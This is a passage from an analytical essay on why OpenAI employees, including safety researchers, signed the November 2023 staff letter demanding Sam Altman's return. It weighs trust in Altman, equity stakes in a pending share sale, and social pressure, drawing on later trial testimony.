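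If most signers were bluffing about leaving, the objection about the threat is somewhat weaker, because the letter was not pushing many people to leave. But the case for signing is weaker too, because the third outcome would have been a much larger OpenAI than the signers imagined, still under a board that put the Charter first. Even if half the staff had left, about 385 people would have remained, nearly four times as many as OpenAI had in March 2019, although losing its leading researchers would have mattered more than the headcount. A safety researcher who knew that her colleagues were bluffing had good reason to let the board call the bluff. Campbell's explanation holds up only if she believed that her colleagues would leave, and from what she told the jury, she did believe it.

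## The view that they trusted Altman more than the board

To sign the staff letter, an employee only had to trust Altman more than she trusted the directors, either because she thought well of him or because she thought badly of them. Employees worked under Altman, but most barely knew the three outside directors. Even Sutskever, who sat on the board with them, said in his 2025 deposition that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley frequently in 2023 before they began discussing Altman. He saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings.

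### Loyalty to Altman, to colleagues and to the mission

Chelsea Voss, whom OpenAI hired in 2019 as an engineer to work directly on alignment, gave a detailed public statement of trust in Altman. On the Tuesday after the letter, while the talks continued, she posted a thread addressed partly to the board. She wrote that over four years Altman and Brockman had "earned my trust, over and over and over again". She also said she felt safe speaking her mind to the leadership, which fits poorly with Toner's later claim that staff feared retaliation. She urged the directors to consider the value OpenAI had created for millions of people, and said she chose to keep building "with these excellent leaders".

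One passage seems aimed at other people who worried about AI risk. Voss recalled that early in her career she was a "rationalist", part of a community that prizes careful reasoning and has long worried about AI. A colleague from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, noticed she was being cliquish and reminded her to listen to everyone else too. Toner had moved in similar circles and once worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. Voss may have meant that a shared background was no reason to side with the directors, though she didn't say so.

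Her thread is first-hand and she put her name to it, so at least one person who came to OpenAI for alignment trusted Altman. But she wrote it while hundreds of colleagues were publicly backing him, when anyone with doubts had good reason to keep quiet. She also described what Altman was like as a boss, whereas the directors complained about how he treated the board. Murati testified that he had a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider. If Murati was right, many employees would have had only good experiences of him.

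Mądry's resignation is better evidence because it came on the first night, before there was a staff letter to sign or a Microsoft offer to accept, so he was not following the colleagues who signed on Monday. He led the Preparedness team, which was responsible for tracking OpenAI's catastrophic risks, and he did not give the directors the benefit of the doubt. His loyalty may not have been to Altman in particular, though. Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor left the same night, and Mądry could have gone with them out of friendship or in protest at how the board had acted.

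Some signers risked their right to stay in the United States as well as their jobs. *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) collects posts from employees in this position. Reiichiro Nakano, a member of the technical staff, was on an H-1B, a visa that requires a sponsoring employer. He was applying for permanent residence and moving his family to the country, and he wrote that many colleagues in a similar position had signed too. Boris Power, the head of applied research, said he would lose his research visa if he resigned, and added, "These are details — onwards with the mission!"

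Neither quoted post mentions Altman, though Carter took these posts as a sign of how much loyalty Altman inspired. Nakano was confident that "we will be taken care of", which suggests he was counting on his colleagues or a new employer. Power appealed to the mission. The slogan many employees posted that weekend, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was about the staff.

The kind of loyalty matters because only people loyal to Altman personally needed him back. People loyal to their colleagues could have worked under another chief executive if everyone had stayed, and people loyal to the mission would have wanted to know who would replace the directors. Voss's loyalty was plainly to Altman himself, at least in part. Campbell and Sutskever, the two signers with a safety background who have explained their signatures under oath, did not give trust in Altman as their reason.

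### What the directors told the staff

On the day of the firing, employees at the all-hands meeting asked Sutskever whether it was a coup. He said he could see why they chose the word but disagreed with it. Someone then asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern such an important company, and he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it".

On Sunday the board tried again to explain its decision. The directors said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They told employees that the decision was "not about any singular incident" (Cao, 2023, Observer). So the staff learned that there was a pattern, but the directors gave no examples of it.

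Sutskever did give employees two examples, according to a Business Insider report from that week: Altman had given the same project to two people, and he had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. Few found these examples convincing. Managers often assign overlapping work, sometimes on purpose, and an executive who describes an employee differently to two people may have changed his mind. Neither example had any obvious connection to safety.

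The first example may have been part of something more serious. Sutskever said in his deposition that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and in his memo to the directors he treated this as lying. If that was the same episode, the staff heard the least alarming version.

Altman's side was also talking to employees. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to Piedmont Exedra. She was repeating what others had told the board, so her testimony is weak evidence of their exact words. But employees could easily have had a personal call that weekend from someone they knew, when all they had from the board was a few sentences from directors they had hardly met.

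### What most of the staff did not know

Before the firing, Sutskever had secretly written the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman. He said in his deposition that they had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should fire him. At the trial he confirmed that he had been considering action for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reported. He had also secretly written a similar memo about Brockman. Sutskever nevertheless became one of the most famous signers of the staff letter, which demanded that both men return.

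Murati's role would probably have surprised them more. Sutskever said most or all of his screenshots came from her. Yet her name was first on the staff letter, as Field points out. In the early hours of that Monday, she had texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the firing.

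A safety researcher who saw Murati's name at the top of the list could reasonably infer that Murati knew why the board had acted, and that its reasons were poor, since she had signed. The researcher had no way of knowing that Murati had supplied much of the board's evidence.

Murati may not have meant that evidence to be used in this way. She testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times. Her complaints about him go back at least to September 2022, when she wrote a list, apparently shared with him, that objected to "constant panic" and shifting priorities. A frustrated executive might write such a list to a boss she hoped would improve. She told the court that her problem with Altman was chaos and had nothing to do with safety. That is harder to reconcile with Karen Hao's account in The Atlantic,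 cited by Fortune (2025), that Murati told staff members in 2023 she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". If so, a few employees knew of her doubts before the firing.

Toner and McCauley gave their reasons under oath. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". She also cited concerns two of his executives had raised and what she called his manipulation of board processes.

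She gave examples. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported from the trial that nobody told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. Field and Lopatto add that Altman had not been entirely candid with the directors about his interest in OpenAI's startup fund. There was also a dispute over a paper Toner had co-written, which criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Altman allegedly told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified this was untrue.

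McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events". She had once been cautiously optimistic about a nonprofit board controlling the company, but this only worked if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also believed that others at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. One of the board's warning signs was the release of GPT-4 in India, which also led to the complaints that Microsoft had skipped a safety review.

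Murati probably gave the most important testimony for a safety researcher. OpenAI had an internal safety board, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed new models before release. Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared one model to skip this review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found his account differed from Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the review.

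Little of this was public in November 2023. Toner described some of the incidents on a podcast in May 2024 and said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. A transcript of Sutskever's deposition, which covered his memo, was public by early November 2025. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reported that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026, including partial depositions of Murati, Toner and McCauley.

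### Why the directors said so little

Wiggers (2023) reported in TechCrunch that the directors cited possible legal challenges when people pressed them to explain. The worry was reasonable, because investors were already considering legal action that weekend and the directors would have had to defend in court a detailed public accusation that Altman had lied.

The directors had a different reason for secrecy before the firing. Sutskever testified that he kept his memo from Altman because, if Altman had known of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the outside directors as a disappearing message because he feared a leak. That explains why nobody warned Altman or the staff, but the reason no longer applied by Friday afternoon, when Altman already knew.

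The directors could hardly have published the memo without exposing their witnesses, Sutskever and Murati, and Murati was by then the interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati did not seem to understand her "pivotal role" in making the decision legitimate. Field reported that Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By Monday both Sutskever and Murati had signed the letter against the board.

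But the directors could have told the staff about ChatGPT and the startup fund without relying on either witness, since they knew about both themselves. Saying that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter seems to have carried little legal risk. Toner still gave no examples when she resigned at the end of November. Posting as hlntnr (2023), she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

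The more often a board with good reasons would keep quiet, the less a signer should have read into the silence. Suppose she began the weekend thinking the directors were equally likely to have good reasons or bad ones. If directors with good reasons would say this little 20% of the time, and directors with bad ones 80% of the time, her confidence that they had good reasons should fall from 50% to 20%. Now suppose she learned that their main witnesses were senior colleagues who would not speak publicly. She might raise the first figure from 20% to 60%, and her confidence would then fall only to 43%. These numbers are invented, but they show why staff who did not know about the witnesses had reason to judge the board more harshly than its evidence deserved.

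### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman rejected the accusations at the trial, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. He also testified that he had told them it was "a terrible way to execute" the decision, Lopatto (2026) reported for The Verge. That complaint was about process, as was the first complaint in the staff letter.

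OpenAI's main reply is the WilmerHale review. A committee of the new board hired the law firm on 8 December 2023, and the firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were "the right leaders for OpenAI".

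The findings are less one-sided. WilmerHale criticised the old directors for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that they had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. But it concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", and that their public statement had given their reasons accurately. The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" means that the directors were not obliged to fire him. They could still have had good grounds to do so, but the summary does not say whether they did, or whether Altman had misled them.

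WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Toner had said much the same when she resigned. The finding conflicts with a Reuters story by Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), in which two anonymous sources said a letter from several researchers warning of a dangerous discovery was one cause of the firing. Reuters had not seen that letter, so WilmerHale's finding deserves more weight. Murati's texts are harder to dismiss than the Reuters story, because she told Altman directly, on the night before the staff letter, that the directors did not want his "hand on agi".

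The accounts are consistent if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but thought they could not rely on Altman to tell them when one was. A safety researcher might reasonably call that a safety concern even though WilmerHale did not.

There are reasons to be careful with the review. OpenAI released only a short summary, and the signers of the staff letter had suggested Taylor as a director before he led the board that received the findings. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened, and that this concerned her more than anything else. She is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for one of his companies, so she is not a neutral witness. Sutskever, however, who had more reason than most to complain, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on the independence of Taylor or Summers.

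### Whether a well-informed researcher would still have wanted the board to go

A researcher who had read all of this on 20 November could still have found the directors unfit. Their most important power was to remove a chief executive, and they used it badly. Toner conceded in her testimony that they had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had not pulled their personnel files. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of Murati's claims with the people involved. One was that Altman had lost his previous job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

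The directors also made Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend the firing, and they did not foresee how the staff would react. Someone who cares about safety has more reason than an ordinary employee to worry about this, because the board might one day have to stop the release of a dangerous model against the wishes of the whole company. These directors could not sustain Altman's firing for a week. Sutskever said that he had discussed Toner's removal from the board with Altman that autumn and had at one point supported it, so a sceptic could think that she backed the firing partly to keep her seat.

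The case against trusting Altman over the board starts with the fact that a part-time board can find out little for itself. Its outside members depended on Altman for most of what they knew, and two of them testified that they could no longer trust what he told them. David Schizer, a law professor who appeared as an expert for Musk, was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and lied about it. He said that no board could accept this, even if the model was safe. Musk was paying him $1,500 an hour, and the assumption overstated what happened, since by Murati's account the model did get its review. But she also testified that Altman's claim about the lawyers was false. The model might have skipped the review if she hadn't checked that claim.

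On this view, some of the directors' decisions were also less foolish than they looked. Advance warning would have given Altman time to organise against them, as he did within hours of the firing. Consulting investors would have invited the commercial pressure that the nonprofit was designed to resist. The directors' serious mistake was failing to explain themselves, and a better statement might have fixed that without anyone resigning. Murati also testified that the problems with Altman continued after his return.

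The case against Altman looks much stronger now than it did that Monday, mainly because of Murati's testimony about the safety review. The case against the directors' competence has hardly weakened, and the trial added to it. The signers demanded both that the directors resign and that Altman return, though neither demand required the other. A safety researcher with all of this evidence could easily have supported the first demand, as Leike did without signing, but she would have had much more trouble supporting the second. She could have asked for new directors who would hear both sides before deciding whether Altman should come back, but the letter did not include that option.

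## The view that they signed for the money

Even an employee with no opinion of Altman's honesty had a financial reason to want him back. OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity that they could rarely sell, and when the board fired Altman, investors were about to buy some of it at three times the price from earlier that year. A few weeks later, one employee told Business Insider, in Sohail's summary, that they did not think Altman was the best chief executive, but millions of dollars were at stake.

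### How OpenAI paid its staff

OpenAI gave its employees profit participation units, or PPUs, which entitle the holder to a share of the company's future profits but not to ownership of the company. Sherwood News explained that if OpenAI never made a profit, anyone who had kept their units would get nothing for them. Employees did not have to pay for their PPUs, whereas they would have had to pay to exercise stock options. The units vested over four years, 25% each year.

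New employees also owned none of their promised equity until they reached a vesting cliff, which in 2023 was probably at 12 months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had shortened the wait from the industry standard of 12 months to six in April 2025, and was now ending it.

Base salaries typically started at $300,000, according to Sohail, and came with an equity package worth $2 million over four years. That is $500,000 of equity a year, or about 62% of an employee's pay. Some people received much more.

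OpenAI was a private company, so nobody could sell PPUs on a stock exchange. Employees had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy their units at a set price. HRKatha, a human resources news site, noted that OpenAI would issue no new equity in the sale planned for late 2023, so the investors' money would go to the employees. A failed sale would therefore have cost the sellers money without directly reducing the funds for OpenAI's research, including its safety research.

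### The $86 billion sale

Earlier in 2023, some employees had sold units at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $27 billion, The Information reported. HRKatha puts the April valuation at about $28 billion. By October, investors were discussing a valuation of $86 billion.

The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led the new sale, which was in its final stages when the board fired Altman. The offer was due to end at the beginning of December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or thought it would be at a lower price. The Information later updated the article to say that by that night the sale "appeared safe", as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday night the board turned Altman down. Shontell (2023) wrote on Monday morning, in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, that the investors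 had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without him.

Employees following the news could see the sale's prospects rise and fall with Altman's chances of returning, so they did not have to work out for themselves that their money was connected to his job.

Shontell also wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the staff letter, though she did not name the firm or give a source. If she was right, people with a lot of money in the company influenced the letter's demands. But many staff may not have known this when they signed, so it is poor evidence of their own motives.

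The sale resumed after Altman's return. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023) reported on 1 December that employees would have an extra month to decide whether to take part. OpenAI had completed the sale by mid-February at the full $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Signers who were able to sell got the price they had been in danger of losing, but they would have got it whatever their reason for signing.

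### What one stake was worth

A hypothetical employee might have held PPUs worth $3 million at a valuation of $86 billion. If the valuation fell back to $28 billion, her stake would be worth $3 million × 28/86, or about $977,000. At $27 billion it would be worth about $942,000. Either way she would lose roughly $2 million on paper, and she might find no buyer for the rest.

| What happens to OpenAI | What happens to her $3 million |
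|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | She keeps it, and can turn some of it into cash if she is eligible to sell |
| OpenAI continues at its earlier valuation | It falls to just under $1 million, perhaps with no buyer |
| OpenAI breaks up | It may be worth nothing |
| She moves to Microsoft with her colleagues | It depends on whether Microsoft replaces her lost equity |

Altman's return was the best or joint best of these for her bank account.

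But wanting Altman back is not quite the same as having a reason to sign. Suppose her signature alone raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point. If his return was worth $2 million to her, signing was worth $2,000. That is plenty for someone who had no objection to the letter. It is very little for a safety researcher who thought the directors were right and that removing them would make AI more dangerous. (Someone who signed to protect safety work had just as little influence, but she might have thought that so much was at stake for the world that even a tiny change in the odds was worth it.)

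Money could also have influenced signers without their noticing. A person who stands to lose $2 million may find the arguments for Altman more convincing than she otherwise would. This is probably the most plausible version of the money explanation for safety staff. It is probably also the hardest to test, because signers with this bias could sincerely say, even under oath, that they acted out of concern for the company or its mission.

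### Who could have sold

The pending sale offered immediate cash only to people who already owned PPUs. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time of the earlier sale, according to The Information, and about 770 in November, so at least 370 people, or 48% of the staff, had joined during 2023. With a 12-month cliff, none of them owned any PPUs yet. At most 32 employees never signed the letter, so at least 338 of these new hires signed it. The figure of 400 is round and may have been out of date, but only a large error would change the conclusion that hundreds of signers could not have sold anything that winter.

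The rules on who could sell were probably stricter still. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reported that sellers in a December 2024 sale must have received their equity more than two years earlier. Only about 400 current and former employees qualified, when OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff. Fortune (2025) reported that a later sale also required at least two years at the company. New hires' PPUs seem to have carried a two-year lock in 2023 too. If so, the 2023 sale excluded anyone who had joined after about the end of 2021, nearly a year before the release of ChatGPT.

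That would have ruled out some of the superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in mid-2023. Aschenbrenner, a member from the start, told Patel that he was "right before my cliff" when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. Any signatory who joined when he did had no PPUs to sell either. Among longer-serving safety staff, Campbell had arrived in 2021 and Voss in 2019, so both may have been eligible, although neither has publicly given money as a reason for signing.

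People who could not sell that winter still had a lot to lose. A researcher who joined in mid-2023 with $2 million of PPUs, priced at a valuation of $28 billion, would have held units worth about $6.1 million at a valuation of $86 billion. To collect that money, she needed OpenAI to survive, and she needed to stay until the units vested. Signing helped OpenAI survive if it brought Altman back. But if the directors had refused to resign and she had carried out her threat to leave, she would have given up the whole package.

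Some people who worry about AI risk have large stakes in OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, counted himself among "all of us who care about AGI risk" in a 2024 post that Zvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes. He confirmed to Musk's lawyers at the trial that his equity was worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. OpenAI's valuation had risen a great deal by then, so his figure doesn't show how much safety staff held in 2023.

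### What Microsoft promised to pay

The financial risk of leaving OpenAI depended on what Microsoft would pay. According to Sohail, one employee doubted that Microsoft's verbal promise to match their pay would cover the equity they would lose by leaving.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, made the promise publicly on Tuesday 21 November, telling OpenAI's staff that they had a role at Microsoft "that matches your compensation", according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. More than 700 people had already signed, so his post came too late to influence nearly all of them. He also did not say whether "compensation" included PPUs and, if so, at what price. SemiAnalysis, an outside analyst, speculated that Microsoft would give key employees its own stock to replace their PPUs. Salesforce's offer to OpenAI researchers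 explicitly covered equity as well as cash, Jones reported.

If staff had believed that Microsoft would replace all of their equity, they would have had less financial reason to care whether Altman returned to OpenAI or they followed him to Microsoft. Signing for other reasons would also have been less risky, because they could have carried out their threat to leave without losing money. But on Monday staff had only an informal promise that left the most valuable part vague, so they still had a strong financial motive for wanting Altman back.

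Employees who moved might also have lost the chance to sell PPUs they already owned. Until June 2024, OpenAI's official tender offers excluded former employees who worked for competitors, Newsio (2024) reported. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, but Altman's new research group there would have competed with OpenAI, at least for staff. It is unclear how OpenAI would have applied the rule to hundreds of people who had joined its biggest backer.

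### People who put their equity at risk

The actions of several senior people do not fit a purely financial explanation. Mądry, Pachocki and Sidor quit on the Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, which put at least their unvested PPUs at risk. They could reasonably expect other well-paid work, but someone mainly concerned about the pending sale would have waited to see what happened to it. Sutskever had a very large holding both when he voted to fire Altman and when he signed the letter three days later. The holding did not deter him from the vote, though he had not expected the staff to revolt and may not have realised how much the vote could cost him.

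The best-known examples of safety staff giving up money come from the following year. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. In a statement that Zvi reprinted, he wrote that the paperwork and his communications with OpenAI made it clear he would lose his vested equity within 60 days. He and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more.

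OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, as Futurism noted, so Kokotajlo may have kept his. His refusal is still good evidence of what he was willing to give up, because he expected to lose the equity when he refused.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, had not reached his vesting cliff, so he did not yet own the equity, and OpenAI offered it to him if he signed. He told Patel that it was worth "close to a million dollars" and that he refused because "freedom is priceless." By the time of the interview, he was setting up an investment firm with backing from several wealthy technology investors. A million dollars may have mattered less to him than to a colleague without such prospects, although it is unclear from the interview what plans he had when he refused.

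These refusals show that money did not decide everything for everyone who worked on safety at OpenAI. They are weak evidence about why people signed the staff letter, because neither man is known to have signed it. Aschenbrenner refused to sign, and Kokotajlo's name was missing from the copy with 702 names. If people signed mainly for the money, an unusual number of the non-signers should be willing to give it up, as these two seem to have been. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but their refusals are not evidence against the view that their colleagues signed for the money.

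We also know about both men because they turned the terms down. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a Vox report that the exit agreement prohibited people who accepted it from acknowledging that it existed. A safety researcher who took the equity was therefore much less likely to talk about her choice. Kokotajlo also faced a different choice from the employees who signed the letter. By 2024 he had lost confidence in OpenAI and was deciding whether to accept a lifelong ban on criticising it. In November 2023 an employee could sign the letter without giving up her right to criticise anyone, and many believed that signing would save the company.

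### What staff knew about the exit terms in 2023

Vox made the exit terms public in May 2024, six months after the staff letter. Few employees seem to have understood them before then. New hires did sign paperwork saying they would have to agree to a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. But a general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, and the phrase doesn't suggest a lifelong ban on criticism. Former employees who had signed the full agreement could not warn their old colleagues.

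OpenAI's leaders said they had not known either. Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and i should have", in a post that Pixel Envy reproduces. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it only about a month earlier. But Vox obtained company documents with both men's signatures. It also reported, in a passage that Hasnain quotes, that Kwon had signed a separation letter stating the 60-day condition in plain language.

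Todor Markov, one of the first 505 people to sign the staff letter, later said in a court declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his knowledge of the exit practices and his involvement in them (Fortune, 2025). Markov had moved to Anthropic by then, and his declaration supported a brief in Musk's lawsuit, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, he had publicly backed Altman's return in 2023, and he was describing something that employees found out about only afterwards.

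Most signers probably assumed that they would keep their vested PPUs if they left. Had they known about the exit terms, they would have seen that leaving for Microsoft could force them to choose between that equity and the right to criticise OpenAI. They would then have seen that they had considerably more to lose by carrying out the letter's threat.

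## The view that they signed under pressure

Some employees may have signed because anyone who refused would end up on a short, visible list of people who had not backed their chief executive. Even an employee who wanted Altman back, whether to protect safety work, out of trust or for the money, did not have to sign the letter herself. If 700 colleagues signed and the directors gave in, he would return without her signature.

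### What one signature could change

Suppose an employee thought the directors would give in once the letter reached a certain number of signatures, and considered every number from 1 to 770 equally likely. Her signature would then have had a 1 in 770 chance (0.13%) of being the one that made them give in. Even that estimate is too high, because the directors had still not given in on Monday night, when the letter had 747 names. Sutskever's and Murati's signatures mattered much more, but very few people had that much influence.

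So a shared wish for Altman's return doesn't by itself explain why each person signed. But because signing took little effort, the added wish to stand with her colleagues could have been enough for a supporter to sign. People vote in large elections for similar reasons.

An employee who was undecided, or who thought the directors were right, would not have signed to express support for Altman. If her signature had any effect, it might have made the outcome worse in her view. She could still have signed to avoid personal consequences, such as an awkward conversation with her manager or a worse future at the company. Pressure therefore mainly explains the signatures of people with doubts, and safety staff had more reason than most to have doubts.

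### How the letter reached an undecided employee

On Saturday, Murati, then the interim chief executive, joined staff in publicly supporting Altman and Brockman, in what SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts". Fortune (2023) described the posts reading "OpenAI is nothing without its people" as a call to arms. On Sunday night, Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return, and dozens of them announced internally that they were quitting (Efrati, *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return*).

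The letter then spread overnight. The Information (2023) reported Microsoft's offer at 12:17 am in San Francisco and the letter at 6:49 am, by which time Sutskever had signed. By 11:33 am the letter had more than 700 signatures. If people began signing only after Microsoft's offer, which the letter mentions, nearly all the signatures came within about eleven hours, many of them in the middle of the night.

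Fortune (2024) noted that Sutskever's name was close behind Murati's at the top of the letter, and that other top executives had also signed. An employee who had slept through all this woke to a letter her bosses already supported. She had little time to think and no detailed explanation from the directors.

She could also see who had signed. Staying quiet on Saturday was easy to explain because nobody kept a list of who had posted a heart. But anyone could compare the letter's signatures with the staff of a 770-person company, and the comparison became easier as more people signed. When the letter had 505 names, 265 employees had not signed. That number fell to 68 when the letter had 702 names, and to 23 when it had 747.

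Some signers spoke as if nobody disagreed. "Everyone at @OpenAI is united," the research scientist Noam Brown posted on Monday, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). He added that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". He may have been describing the mood around him accurately, but a colleague with doubts could have read the post and concluded that she was alone.

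### Thresholds and hidden opinions

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how people's decisions can depend on one another. He gave each person in a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the costs for that person. His main example was a riot, but he thought the same reasoning applied to strikes and voting.

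If ten employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the employee with a threshold of 0 will sign before anyone else has. Her signature is enough for the colleague whose threshold is 1, their two signatures are enough for the colleague whose threshold is 2, and this continues until all ten have signed.

If one threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first employee still signs, but nobody follows her because everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet the letter has one signature instead of ten. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what the members of a group want from what the group does.

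OpenAI's letter was less fragile than this example. Dozens of people had announced that they were quitting before any signatures were visible. If fifty of them signed straight away, the letter could stall only if everyone else was waiting for more than fifty. One more hesitant person near the start would not have stopped it.

An employee could also have had a high threshold for reasons other than fear. She might have waited for 400 signatures because she would move to Microsoft only if most of her colleagues came too, or because she thought that 400 people, including Murati, probably knew something she didn't. In either case, she could have meant what she signed.

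In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran defined preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In his model, a person deciding what to say in public weighs her effect on the group's decision, how others will treat her, and the satisfaction of being honest. In a large group her effect on the decision is close to zero, as it was for most people who signed the staff letter, so she is left weighing her reputation against her honesty.

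As more people publicly take one side, being seen on the other becomes riskier, and some holdouts give in. Each one who does adds to the pressure on the rest. Kuran argued that this was why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell in 1989, since people who privately opposed them could not see how many others did too.

An OpenAI employee who agreed with the directors might have been willing to be one of 265 employees who had not signed, but not one of 68. If so, preference falsification should be most common among the last people to sign. This is hard to check because the problems with the shared document mean that people who signed late did not necessarily hesitate.

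If Campbell's testimony is accurate, her signature was probably not preference falsification, because she preferred Altman's return to the alternative she expected. But her signature also covered everything else in the letter, including the claim that the directors lacked competence. A signer who wanted Altman back but thought the directors competent would have misstated part of her opinion, and it is hard to say when such a compromise becomes falsification.

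### What Aschenbrenner and Toner said about pressure

Aschenbrenner's account is first-hand but very short. He told Patel that he didn't sign "despite pressure to do so", without saying who pressured him or how. The pressure could have been anything from a manager's warning to a string of friendly messages with a link to the letter. He also didn't say whether others on the superalignment team were pressured too.

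Signers have said little under their own names about feeling pressured. In press accounts of their testimony, neither Campbell nor Sutskever gave pressure from colleagues as a reason. This is weak evidence against this view, since people rarely volunteer that they signed something because they were afraid.

Toner gave a much broader account in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She thought the press had underreported "how scared people are to go against Sam". She said employees had seen Altman retaliate against people for past criticism. When colleagues began calling for his return, she said, those who had had bad experiences with him found it very hard to object because they feared he would make their lives miserable if he stayed in power.

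She also described another kind of pressure, saying that people inside the company heard early on that the only options were for Altman to return at once with a new board of his choosing or for the company to be destroyed. She pointed out that the eventual outcome was neither. Besides fear, she mentioned the pending share sale, people's affection for their teams and their worries about their jobs.

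As an outside director, Toner probably heard much of this second-hand. She did not name anyone who signed out of fear or describe a particular case of retaliation. She also had an interest in arguing that the revolt against her was less sincere than it looked. Altman answered that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review of her claims, makes that reply. It guesses that a journalist could find at least five employees at almost any large American company who would say anonymously that they were scared of their chief executive. If that is right, Toner's account shows little about Altman in particular. But even without an unusually frightening boss, an employee might have signed out of ordinary caution, to protect herself, since signing was quick and people could see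 who had refused.

The review's better answer to Toner's complaint about the two options is that the threat to the company seems to have been real mainly because so many employees were threatening to quit. Staff heard that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and by Monday that may have been largely true, although their own signatures helped make it true.

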